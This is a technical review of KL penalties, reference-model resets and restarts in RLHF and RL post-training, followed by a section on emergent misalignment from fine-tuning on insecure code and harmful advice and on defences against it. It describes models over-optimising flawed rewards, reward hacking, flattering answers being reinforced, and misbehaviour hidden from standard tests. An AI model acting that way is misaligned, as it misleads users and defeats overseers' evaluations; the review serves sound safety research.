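A much stronger penalty does have an effect in a similar set-up. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for a single round on the same family of instructions, with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. A penalty alone stopped over-optimisation only at a coefficient of 0.2, 2,000 times Wolf's, and at that strength it significantly reduced the gold reward. When they scored each response by the lowest of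 five reward models, or subtracted points where the five disagreed, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and reduced the gold reward by almost nothing.

The three methods also differed in how much PPO training the final policy had received. After round four, a restarted policy had received 6,000 steps and a continued one 24,000. Some of the damage may therefore come from the amount of training, and a single round of 24,000 steps against a good reward model would have helped to test this.

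Each round also ran to its full length even when the gold reward had collapsed, so the continued policies started from a damaged model. A developer who tested several checkpoints and continued from a good one might have much less trouble. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who does not restart. Their result shows that a badly over-optimised policy is hard to repair by further training, but not that a good policy would get worse with more training.

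### Restarting and pooling the data

The best results came from restarting the policy and training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. Two of the comparisons help separate the effects of these measures.

In one experiment, every policy restarted from the supervised model and only the data varied. Pooling the data from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, most clearly at a KL of 50 to 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons did worse, as did sampling from all rounds while keeping the total constant. But both did far better than the first round and kept the gold reward positive at high KL, so restarting worked even without the full pool.

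The other comparison varied the starting point and kept the data rule the same, with an equal sample from every round. Restarted policies improved each round, while continued ones stopped improving. This is the best evidence that the starting point itself matters. The data still differed, though, because each policy generated the responses for its own next round, and a damaged policy may produce pairs that are less useful for training the reward model.

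Wolf and colleagues don't report a run that continued from the last policy with all the data pooled. A better reward model might have prevented some of the second-round collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooling would protect a policy that never restarts.

The benefit of pooling seems to come mainly from the number of comparisons. The constant-size sample was about as varied as the full pool, which held 4,000 comparisons by round four, but it did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Wolf's first reward model had only 1,000 labels, which is very little. Gao's proxies, though different models, barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000, and Coste and colleagues used 46,000 instructions. Wolf's first round may therefore have collapsed more severely than it would have with more labels, which would exaggerate the advantage of a restart.

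Pooling increases the compute needed to train each reward model in proportion to the number of rounds. To avoid this, the team tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score. None of these methods matched pooling at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close by the fourth round.

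### Anthropic's earlier restarts

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic trained an assistant in 2022. In each round, Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the existing data and trained a new model instead of updating the same one. The researchers noted that this made their use of "online" unusual.

The penalty was weak, as in Wolf's runs. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually deducted less than 0.1 points. The researchers thought it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The restart was their main protection against compounding.

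Anthropic also tested whether the new data helped for reasons other than quantity. It trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness, with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came only from the early models. The other contained equal parts from the early models, models that returned the best of several attempts, and the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is compatible with Wolf's result, which also showed an advantage from comparisons collected from later policies, but Anthropic did not compare restarting with continuing.

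Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected data from several snapshots and several iterations at once. This countered the loss of variety in the data, and the restart restored variety in the policy.

In an earlier stage of the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers traced this to their data. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the model learned what to avoid but saw no examples of a sophisticated reply. A restart discards the policy but keeps the comparison data, so the problem would have returned in the next round. Anthropic partly corrected it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

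### Errors that grow in the reward model

Wolf's reward models became more accurate over the rounds, but this is not guaranteed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines the data that the next reward model learns from. Ordinary training does not account for this influence. A policy can exploit a weakness in the reward model, produce data dominated by that weakness, and reinforce the error.

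They showed the effect in a simulation where the "response" was a point in ten-dimensional space and true quality peaked at one location. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from a buffer of only 50 recent samples. The policy moved towards the peak at first, then drifted away despite a constant penalty on its distance from the origin, which stood in for the KL penalty. The failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one improved the results substantially. Wolf's experiments gave a similar result, with the 160-million-parameter proxies consistently producing higher gold rewards.

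Gauthier and colleagues show that their missing term is the same whether the penalty is measured against a fixed model or the previous policy. A fixed reference may limit how far the policy can follow a reward model's growing errors, but it does not correct them. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 short iterations, with and without a correction for the policy's influence. With another language model as judge, the corrected version won 63% of non-tied comparisons when the correction used the simulated labeller's own preferences, and 55% when it had to estimate the error.

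The simulation and Wolf's experiment differ in too many ways to say which is closer to commercial training. Wolf's team trained each reward model afresh from the same base and, in the best condition, kept all the old comparisons, whereas the simulation kept updating one network on recent data. Wolf's team also acknowledges that no theorem guarantees convergence in their case. The available proof requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's outputs, which is not generally true of PPO.

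### The judge and the cost

One unchanging gold model supplied every label in Wolf's experiment and also measured the result. Human labellers disagree, and over months they may get used to the style of the model they are rating. Either could make a restart less effective, because the flawed judgements would remain in the pooled data. Any drift that the gold model scored highly would also have counted as a success, as with the copied summaries of 2019.

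The size of the models is another reason for caution. Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy by citing Gao's finding that policy size barely affected the shape of the over-optimisation curve, but that finding came from single rounds. No comparable result exists for a large policy that is carried over from one round to the next.

Wolf and colleagues say that repeated restarts limit what later rounds can gain, because each round begins again from the supervised model. They did not observe these lost gains, since no continued or interpolated run overtook the restarted ones. They suspect that interpolation could catch up after more rounds, particularly with larger reward models, which considerably improved its results. Restarting took no extra computing in their experiment, because every round lasted 6,000 steps regardless of its starting point. But the final restarted policy benefited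 directly from only the last 6,000 steps, and anything useful that earlier policies had learned was lost unless training with the reward model produced it again.

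## Moving the reference model during long training runs

Restarting every round from the supervised model stops divergence from compounding, but it discards the trained policy. Developers who want a run to keep improving for thousands of steps can instead keep the policy and reset the reference model to match it. In the ten-round example, such resets removed any fixed limit on cumulative drift. There are still serious arguments for them. The simplest is that a fixed reference penalizes the policy more and more as it learns what its developers want.

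### A reasoning model that stopped improving

*Scaling Up RL*, by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), describes a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model worked on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and a program scored its answers. The team kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.0001, partly to preserve variety in the responses. Their algorithm, GRPO, scores responses relative to one another, so a prompt that always gets the same response provides no training signal.

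When the team extended the first stage of training without changing the settings, scores on competitive programming problems fell sharply. At other points, scores levelled off while the KL from the reference jumped. The team responded with what they call a hard reset, in which they copied a recent version of the policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's state (the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale each update). After the first hard reset, training resumed with the same set-up and validation scores rose again.

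The team made at least three hard resets over eight stages. They report average gains over the initial model of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting answers correctly, which the initial model failed to do even on easy problems.

*ProRL* (2025), by eight of the same researchers, had already used the method. According to Ackermann and colleagues, its reasoning is that the KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and resetting the reference model removes this obstacle. *Scaling Up RL* gives the same explanation, but the coefficient is so small that it is hard to accept in full. With the same coefficient in Wolf's runs, a KL of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points, whereas NVIDIA's model received 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The penalty might have outweighed the reward during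 a sudden spike in the KL, but hardly at ordinary values.

Clearing the optimiser may explain some of the improvement. The team always did this when they moved the reference, and in later stages they also added data, changed the reward and doubled the number of responses per prompt. Their results show that a stalled run can start improving again, but not that the fixed reference caused the stall.

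### Moving the reference in direct preference optimisation

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to preferences. In trust-region DPO, their version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reference model in the loss follows the policy. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference part of the way at every step:

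new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

where the sum is over the weights of the two networks.

A hard update copies the policy into the reference, which resets how strongly each annotated pair of responses affects the policy. This strength is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is β times the amount by which the policy has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference. At the start, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once m reaches 3, the factor is about 0.05 and the pair has little effect. The update returns m to 0 and the factor to 0.5. Because the dataset stays the same, its biases also push the policy in the same direction after each update.

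Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the reference to address a different problem. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to text unlike anything in the data. They suspected that this shift becomes hard to reverse because the loss flattens as training proceeds, and that a new reference would restore the loss's curvature. In a small artificial problem, moving the reference reduced the probability of sequences outside the data.

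They then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge it. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate was 18.2% with a fixed reference and 27.7% with hard updates. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 15.9% to 20.2%. Soft updates gave similar results. The benefit depended on the loss, however. With a related method called IPO, the AlpacaEval score rose from 14.4% to 29.5%, but with another, KTO, it rose only from 14.2% to 16.5%.

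How often the reference model moved also mattered. One experiment compared trust-region DPO with ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts per task, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Some comparisons were ties.

| Steps between hard updates | Reddit summaries: wins / losses against a fixed reference | Dialogue: wins / losses against a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30.4% / 59.6% | 29.6% / 51.0% |
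| 128 | 36.8% / 49.8% | 39.8% / 40.0% |
| 256 | 42.4% / 44.8% | 41.0% / 35.0% |
| 512 | 47.4% / 42.0% | 41.8% / 34.2% |

With updates every 64 steps, the moving reference clearly lost to the fixed one on both tasks in GPT-4's evaluations. The fastest soft update did even worse on summaries, winning 19.0% of comparisons and losing 75.4%. A reference that follows the policy this closely does little to restrain it. Even the best settings won by modest margins in these direct comparisons.

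Gorbatovski and colleagues accept distance from the supervised model as long as the metrics improve. They report that, at the same KL from that model, trust-region policies scored higher than ordinary ones on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, so moving further does not by itself explain the gains. The comparison still relies on GPT-4's judgment of which changes count as improvements.

### Resets against a gold reward model

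Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model to test whether resets raise quality or only the proxy reward. In their first task, summarising Reddit posts, the gold model was an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and the team trained proxy reward models on the labels. They then trained policies with GRPO, either with a fixed reference model or with one reset every 200 steps, and used the gold model to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

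In a second experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A small GPT-4.1 model supplied the preferences and judged the results. In both experiments, they tuned the KL coefficient for each method.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
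| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On summaries, resets greatly improved three of the four policies. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference. Resets did not improve the larger Qwen model, which already won 82.5% of its comparisons. On instructions, resets made little difference to the two smaller models, and the largest did better with a fixed reference. Those runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, and the team ended them early when the win rate stopped improving, which may have left too little time for resets to help.

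The earlier gains from trust-region DPO also did not replicate. On summaries, it came within two percentage points of ordinary DPO for every model, slightly below for both Pythia models and slightly above for both Qwen models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help by avoiding errors in a separate reward model, which DPO does not have. This doesn't explain the large gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured with Llama 3, so the effect in DPO may depend on the model, data and judge.

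Resetting the reference model seems to help most when the reward model is accurate, though the evidence for this is only three runs. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with a new supervised model and a new reward model. The fixed reference won twice, by 25.1% to 22.3% and by 27.6% to 27.1%. Resets won the third run, which had the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%.

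### Why a weaker penalty did not do as well

In theory, k resets under a constant reward should give the same policy as one run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether lowering the coefficient could replace resets in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, comparing a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the other fixed coefficients they tried matched the resets either.

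They also tried lowering the coefficient in stages, to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on, while keeping the initial model as the reference. In theory this gives the same policy as resets at every stage. It did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets.

The formula describes where each stage ends if training finds the exact solution. In practice, training moves through the network's weights and stops somewhere near a solution, and policies with the same proxy reward can differ greatly in quality. Ackermann and colleagues think the worst of these policies exploit sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. If true quality changes more gradually, the reward model must be wrong about at least some of the responses around such a peak.

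The training curves showed signs that the policy settled in a flatter region of the objective between resets of the reference model. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which measures how steeply the objective changes with the weights, became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next reset tied the policy to this flatter region, whereas a weaker penalty for moving away from the initial model would not pull the policy towards it.

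This explanation implies that trainers should wait before moving the reference. In a comparison of intervals, longer ones generally gave a higher gold reward for a given KL from the initial model, though 400 steps required too much compute. The explanation also fits the poor results of trust-region DPO with updates every 64 steps, even though that method has no reward model with peaks to avoid.

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues do this with gradient regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. The trainer computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. On AlpacaFarm, the three sizes of model trained this way won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons, more than with either form of KL penalty.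 Computing the second gradient added little time because generating responses took far longer.

Gradient regularisation removes the reference model, so nothing in the objective limits total drift. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour regions that are flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. A reward model that slightly overrates every flattering answer has this kind of broad error. The method would have no sharp peak to avoid, and a small gradient might falsely reassure anyone monitoring the run.

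### How training can lose the best responses

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument for resets in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They start from response coverage, the average number of attempts a policy needs to produce a response with the highest possible reward. A policy that produces one in every six attempts has a coverage of 6, and lower numbers are better. A policy with good coverage already has the ability that training is meant to bring out. Huang and colleagues show that even when coverage starts out good, training can make the best responses extremely rare before it makes them common.

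In the simplest kind of policy, each response has a score from which the policy computes its probability. A training step changes that score in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best response earns 1 point and has a probability of 20%, the second-best earns 0.9 and has 60%, and the other 20% is spread thinly over many responses that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.74. Each response's score gets a push equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the second-best. When the policy turns the new scores into probabilities, the second-best response gains so much that the best one loses a little probability, even though the average reward rises.

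Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can become severe. They construct a case with one prompt and an initial model that gives a best response at least one time in six. Before training can bring the average reward within ε of the maximum and keep it there, the probability of a best response must fall to a level exponentially small in 1/√ε. The reward rises during this collapse and then stays almost level for a very long time, because training barely changes the probability of a response that the policy almost never writes. The result holds even with exact gradients, with or without a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

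The penalty fails partly because it increases so little when the policy abandons a response. If a policy stops writing a response that had a probability of one in six, and keeps the others in proportion, its KL from the initial model is only log(6/5), or 0.18 nats. At β = 0.01, the resulting penalty is less than 0.002 points. A much stronger penalty would preserve the response but would also keep the policy well below the maximum reward.

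The KL in the other direction, averaged over the initial model's responses instead of the policy's, rises far more. If the response's probability falls from one in six to one in a billion, that KL is about 3 nats. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) measures drift in this direction, always from the same reference model, because this KL is directly sensitive to the loss of what that model could do. A developer could log it during training even if the penalty used the usual direction.

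Resets avoid the collapse by letting each stage use a strong penalty. In the exact solution for each stage, the best responses gain on all the others. After t such stages with a constant reward, the average reward on the single prompt is within β × log C of the maximum divided by t, where C is the initial model's coverage:

shortfall ≤ β × log(C) / t

With a coverage of 6 and β = 1, the reward comes within 0.01 of the maximum after 180 stages. In practice, each stage only approximates the exact solution, but Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound if every approximation is close enough. Throughout training, the best responses to most prompts also stay at least half as likely as they were under the initial model.

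The collapse theorem applies to one constructed case, so it does not establish that ordinary language models behave this way. Huang and colleagues expect them to have the same problem because the constructed case is so simple. Their full guarantees on the number of training steps for resets also cover only policies that adjust weights on top of fixed features, which real training does not do. Within these limits, the theory gives a reason for moving the reference that is unrelated to giving the policy more freedom.

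### When the highest reward is not the best response

The best response here means the one with the highest reward. This definition suits a mathematics problem with a reliable checker. In preference training, however, the reward model may give its highest score to a response that people would reject, and the proof applies equally to that response.

The flattering answer in the ten-round example is such a response, and resetting the reference raised its probability from 10% to 94%. The guarantee that training will not lose the best responses therefore applies to the flattering one. If a fixed reference made that answer rare early on, the delay that Huang and colleagues want to avoid would protect the user.

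Resets therefore make training better at finding behaviour that the reward scores highly. Whether this is desirable depends on the reward, and Ackermann's three AlpacaFarm runs are consistent with that.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) covers training with checkable rewards on a few GPUs and lists "reference drift" among the failures. In this failure, the training reward rises steadily and the KL from the reference climbs without limit, while scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.001, ten times NVIDIA's. The chapter's summary also recommends refreshing the reference about every 100 steps, but the main text warns that this is safe only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. When the reference is supposed to preserve the base model's abilities, refreshing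 it weakens the model's tie to the base model. Verma would rather keep the reference fixed and either raise the coefficient or stop earlier.

These are much the same symptoms that led the NVIDIA team to reset its reference model, but the recommended response is nearly the opposite. NVIDIA has stronger evidence that its approach worked, since validation scores recovered. But its policy had already changed a great deal by then, and resetting at that point can make a damaged model the new reference.

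Resetting the reference model also returns the KL from it to zero, so a developer who monitors only that number will miss the earlier drift. Logging the KL from a saved copy of the initial model would keep that drift visible without restoring the penalty on it. A penalty split between the initial and current models, such as the one He and colleagues studied, would also keep some restraint on the drift.

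### Checkable rewards and learned preferences

Some developers no longer use a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the recipes that dropped it for tasks a program can check. *Scaling Up RL* cites DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork Open Reasoner, all methods for training reasoning models, for the argument that the penalty should be removed because a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. The paper's NVIDIA team replied that this often applies to a base model with no supervised fine-tuning, whereas their own model could already reason coherently when training began.

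A training recipe can keep a divergence penalty while changing the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues count Kimi K2 among the recipes that kept a penalty, but Huang and colleagues explain that Kimi K1.5 and K2 both measure divergence from a recent policy, which is updated during training. They say DeepSeek's training procedures also reset the baseline periodically.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows why success with checkable rewards may not transfer to preferences. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged the response and was also given the correct answer. Both rewards included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

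| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, dropping the KL penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's. With the model judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty, far below where it started. Policies filled their answers with extra brackets and invented tags, which led the judge to score them too highly. The fixed penalty prevented the collapse, but accuracy stayed below the level reached with the rule. The experiment did not include resets, so it does not show how they would perform with a judge this easy to exploit.

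A learned preference model is closer to the judge than to the rule, because both can give a high score to a response that a person would reject. A rule can also reward the wrong thing, and in these experiments unregularised policies over-optimised for the formatting points. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is easy to recognise afterwards, while most preferences have no equivalent check.

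This difference also affects how much *ProRL* and *Scaling Up RL* can reassure someone training on preferences. In *Scaling Up RL*, the validation problems and their correct answers stayed fixed when the reference model moved, so the team could see a decline, reset, and check whether performance had recovered by the same standard. The preference experiments used GPT-4 and the gold reward model as their fixed standards, but these may have shared the training signal's errors. A developer who moves the reference while training on preferences needs another fixed standard that can detect the kind of drift they would consider unacceptable.

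## Keeping close to a safe model while training on harmful data

Gold rewards and win rates measure a policy's performance on the kind of task it was trained on. A penalty for leaving the initial model should also limit changes on other tasks, including ones nobody thought to test. Researchers can check this by studying emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. After Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to selected everyday questions 20% of the time, up from 0% (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*).

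This training is supervised and uses no preferences or reward. The results still bear on preference training because the penalty is of the same kind, one that measures divergence from a fixed initial model, whatever causes it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also produced the side effect through reinforcement learning, in OpenAI's o3-mini, using graders that rewarded incorrect answers. Reward models can generalise in the same way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs raised a Llama-based reward model's preference for harm from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3% in seven domains outside the training data.

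### The defences and the test

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) studies how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models can let a model learn the customer's task without becoming harmful elsewhere. The team trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on four datasets, one of insecure Python code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through about 5,400 examples.

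The penalised version minimised

loss on the example answers + β × KL from the initial model

The team measured the KL on the training examples instead of the model's own responses, by comparing the two models' probabilities for each next token. The penalty therefore did not directly measure how the model changed on unrelated questions. The training changed only a small set of added weights, and switching these off recovered the initial model, so the team did not need to store a second copy.

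The team compared the penalty with four other defences. One penalised the distance between the two models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities. During training, another defence, preventive steering, added a "persona vector", which is a direction in the activations associated with malicious answers. Because the vector already pushed the model towards such answers, training put less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The team removed the vector after training. Inoculation prompting worked similarly, but used an instruction telling the model during training that it was an evil, malicious assistant. The team dropped the instruction afterwards.

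The last defence mixed safe examples into the harmful data, usually adding 5%. The team either drew them at random from a general instruction dataset or selected those to which the initial model gave a much higher probability than did models already misaligned by other harmful datasets. The team left out refusals, which tended to make the trained model less coherent.

The team measured misbehaviour outside the training task with eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excluded gibberish. The team also used thirty held-out questions per dataset to test whether the model had learned the harmful task itself.

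### A large reduction, at the right coefficient

The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the unrelated questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.1.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Activation distance | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
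| Persona vector | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| Random safe data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Selected safe data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty removed 91–92% of the misaligned answers on every dataset. Random safe data removed 87% on average, selected safe data 94% and the persona vector 97%. With the penalty, at most 2.3% of answers were incoherent, compared with 11–23% without a defence. Random safe data sometimes made coherence worse.

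With the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty removed 93% of misaligned answers on average, while adding 5% selected safe data removed 87%. Selected data did better than the penalty when the team added much more of it. Almost all these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on legal data with the penalty, the team reports both 2.2% and 3.0% at the same setting.

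The penalty also made the model worse at the task in the training data, which in this experiment was giving harmful answers. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, even though a developer might welcome it here, because it suggests that the model would also do worse at a customer's legitimate but unusual task. The next table shows both effects for two datasets as the coefficient rises.

| β | Medical: unrelated questions | Medical: training task | Code: unrelated questions | Code: training task |
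|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

As the penalty increased, misbehaviour on unrelated questions fell well before the model stopped learning the task. A coefficient of 0.03 removed most of the misbehaviour for code with almost no effect on learning the task, but only 27% of it for legal advice. The team chose 0.1 after looking at these results, so they had to measure the broad misbehaviour to set the penalty. A developer who had not tested unrelated questions could easily have settled on 0.01, at which the model learned the medical task fully but kept more than three-quarters of the side effect.

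The penalty was not computed on the unrelated questions, so it must have helped by limiting what the model learned from the training text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried gave meaningfully better alignment at the same loss. Broad misalignment is also weaker on prompts unlike the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. This distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were. Perhaps a penalty that halves the overall change is enough to prevent misaligned answers to distant questions but not to nearby ones. The scoring would exaggerate this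 pattern, because a model whose alignment score fell from 90 to 50 would count as unaffected.

### What the eight questions could miss

Eight questions cover little of what users ask, so Li and colleagues built a set of 822 prompts for their own study. Some defences also keep the misbehaviour from showing up in answers to standard questions without removing it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations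 after the insecure code left a similar weakness, and so did inoculation prompting.

This weakens the case for safe data as the better defence, since Kaczér and colleagues ranked it first partly on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so this does not show that the penalty works better. A penalised model may well have the same weakness. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalised model still gave harmful answers to a quarter of the held-out coding questions, and prompts that only resemble coding questions fall somewhere between those and the standard questions.

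A later comparison, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), also left out the KL penalty. It found that mixing in a model's reports about itself worked better on GPT-4.1 than either ordinary safe data or inoculation prompting. The largest proportion tested added 50% more training examples.

### Tasks the initial model would get wrong

To test how much the defences hinder useful changes, Kaczér and colleagues invented a harmless task that contradicts what the initial model has learned. The model has to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols have new meanings. For example, if plus and times swap meanings, "4 + 2" equals 8. In the hardest version, plus means minus, minus means times, times means divide and divide means plus. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

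| Meaning of the symbols | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | KL penalty | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Minus and divide swapped as well | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 32.5% |
| All four changed in rotation | 0.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 38.5% |

The penalty did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic, but when the meaning of the arithmetic was changed in any way, the penalised model learned nothing. In those cases, models trained with every other defence performed about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

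Such a complete failure is surprising at this coefficient. Suppose the initial model gives 8 a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the answer to "4 + 2". If the loss and the penalty are both averages per token, the probability of 8 that minimizes the total at β = 0.1 is still about 90%. The zeros may be partly due to how the code scaled the penalty or to the short training, and each comes from a single run.

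A more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, gave the opposite result. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. This task may require less departure from the initial model than giving plus a new meaning, because the answers are copied from the text. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder customers in practice.

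### The same defences in reinforcement learning

The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, measuring only whether each defence impeded learning. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty, final accuracy was 87.7% at a coefficient of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, the last of which is below the model's accuracy before training. Adding 5% safe data did not impede learning. The persona vector, the most effective defence in the supervised tests on the smaller model, reduced accuracy to 38.3% at the same strength, so a ranking of defences from supervised training may not hold for reinforcement learning.

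*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback in small reinforcement-learning experiments, where a coefficient of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The same coefficient also cancelled a reduction in reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) that training had produced on its own. Staying close to the initial model helps only if that model behaves better than the one training would otherwise produce.

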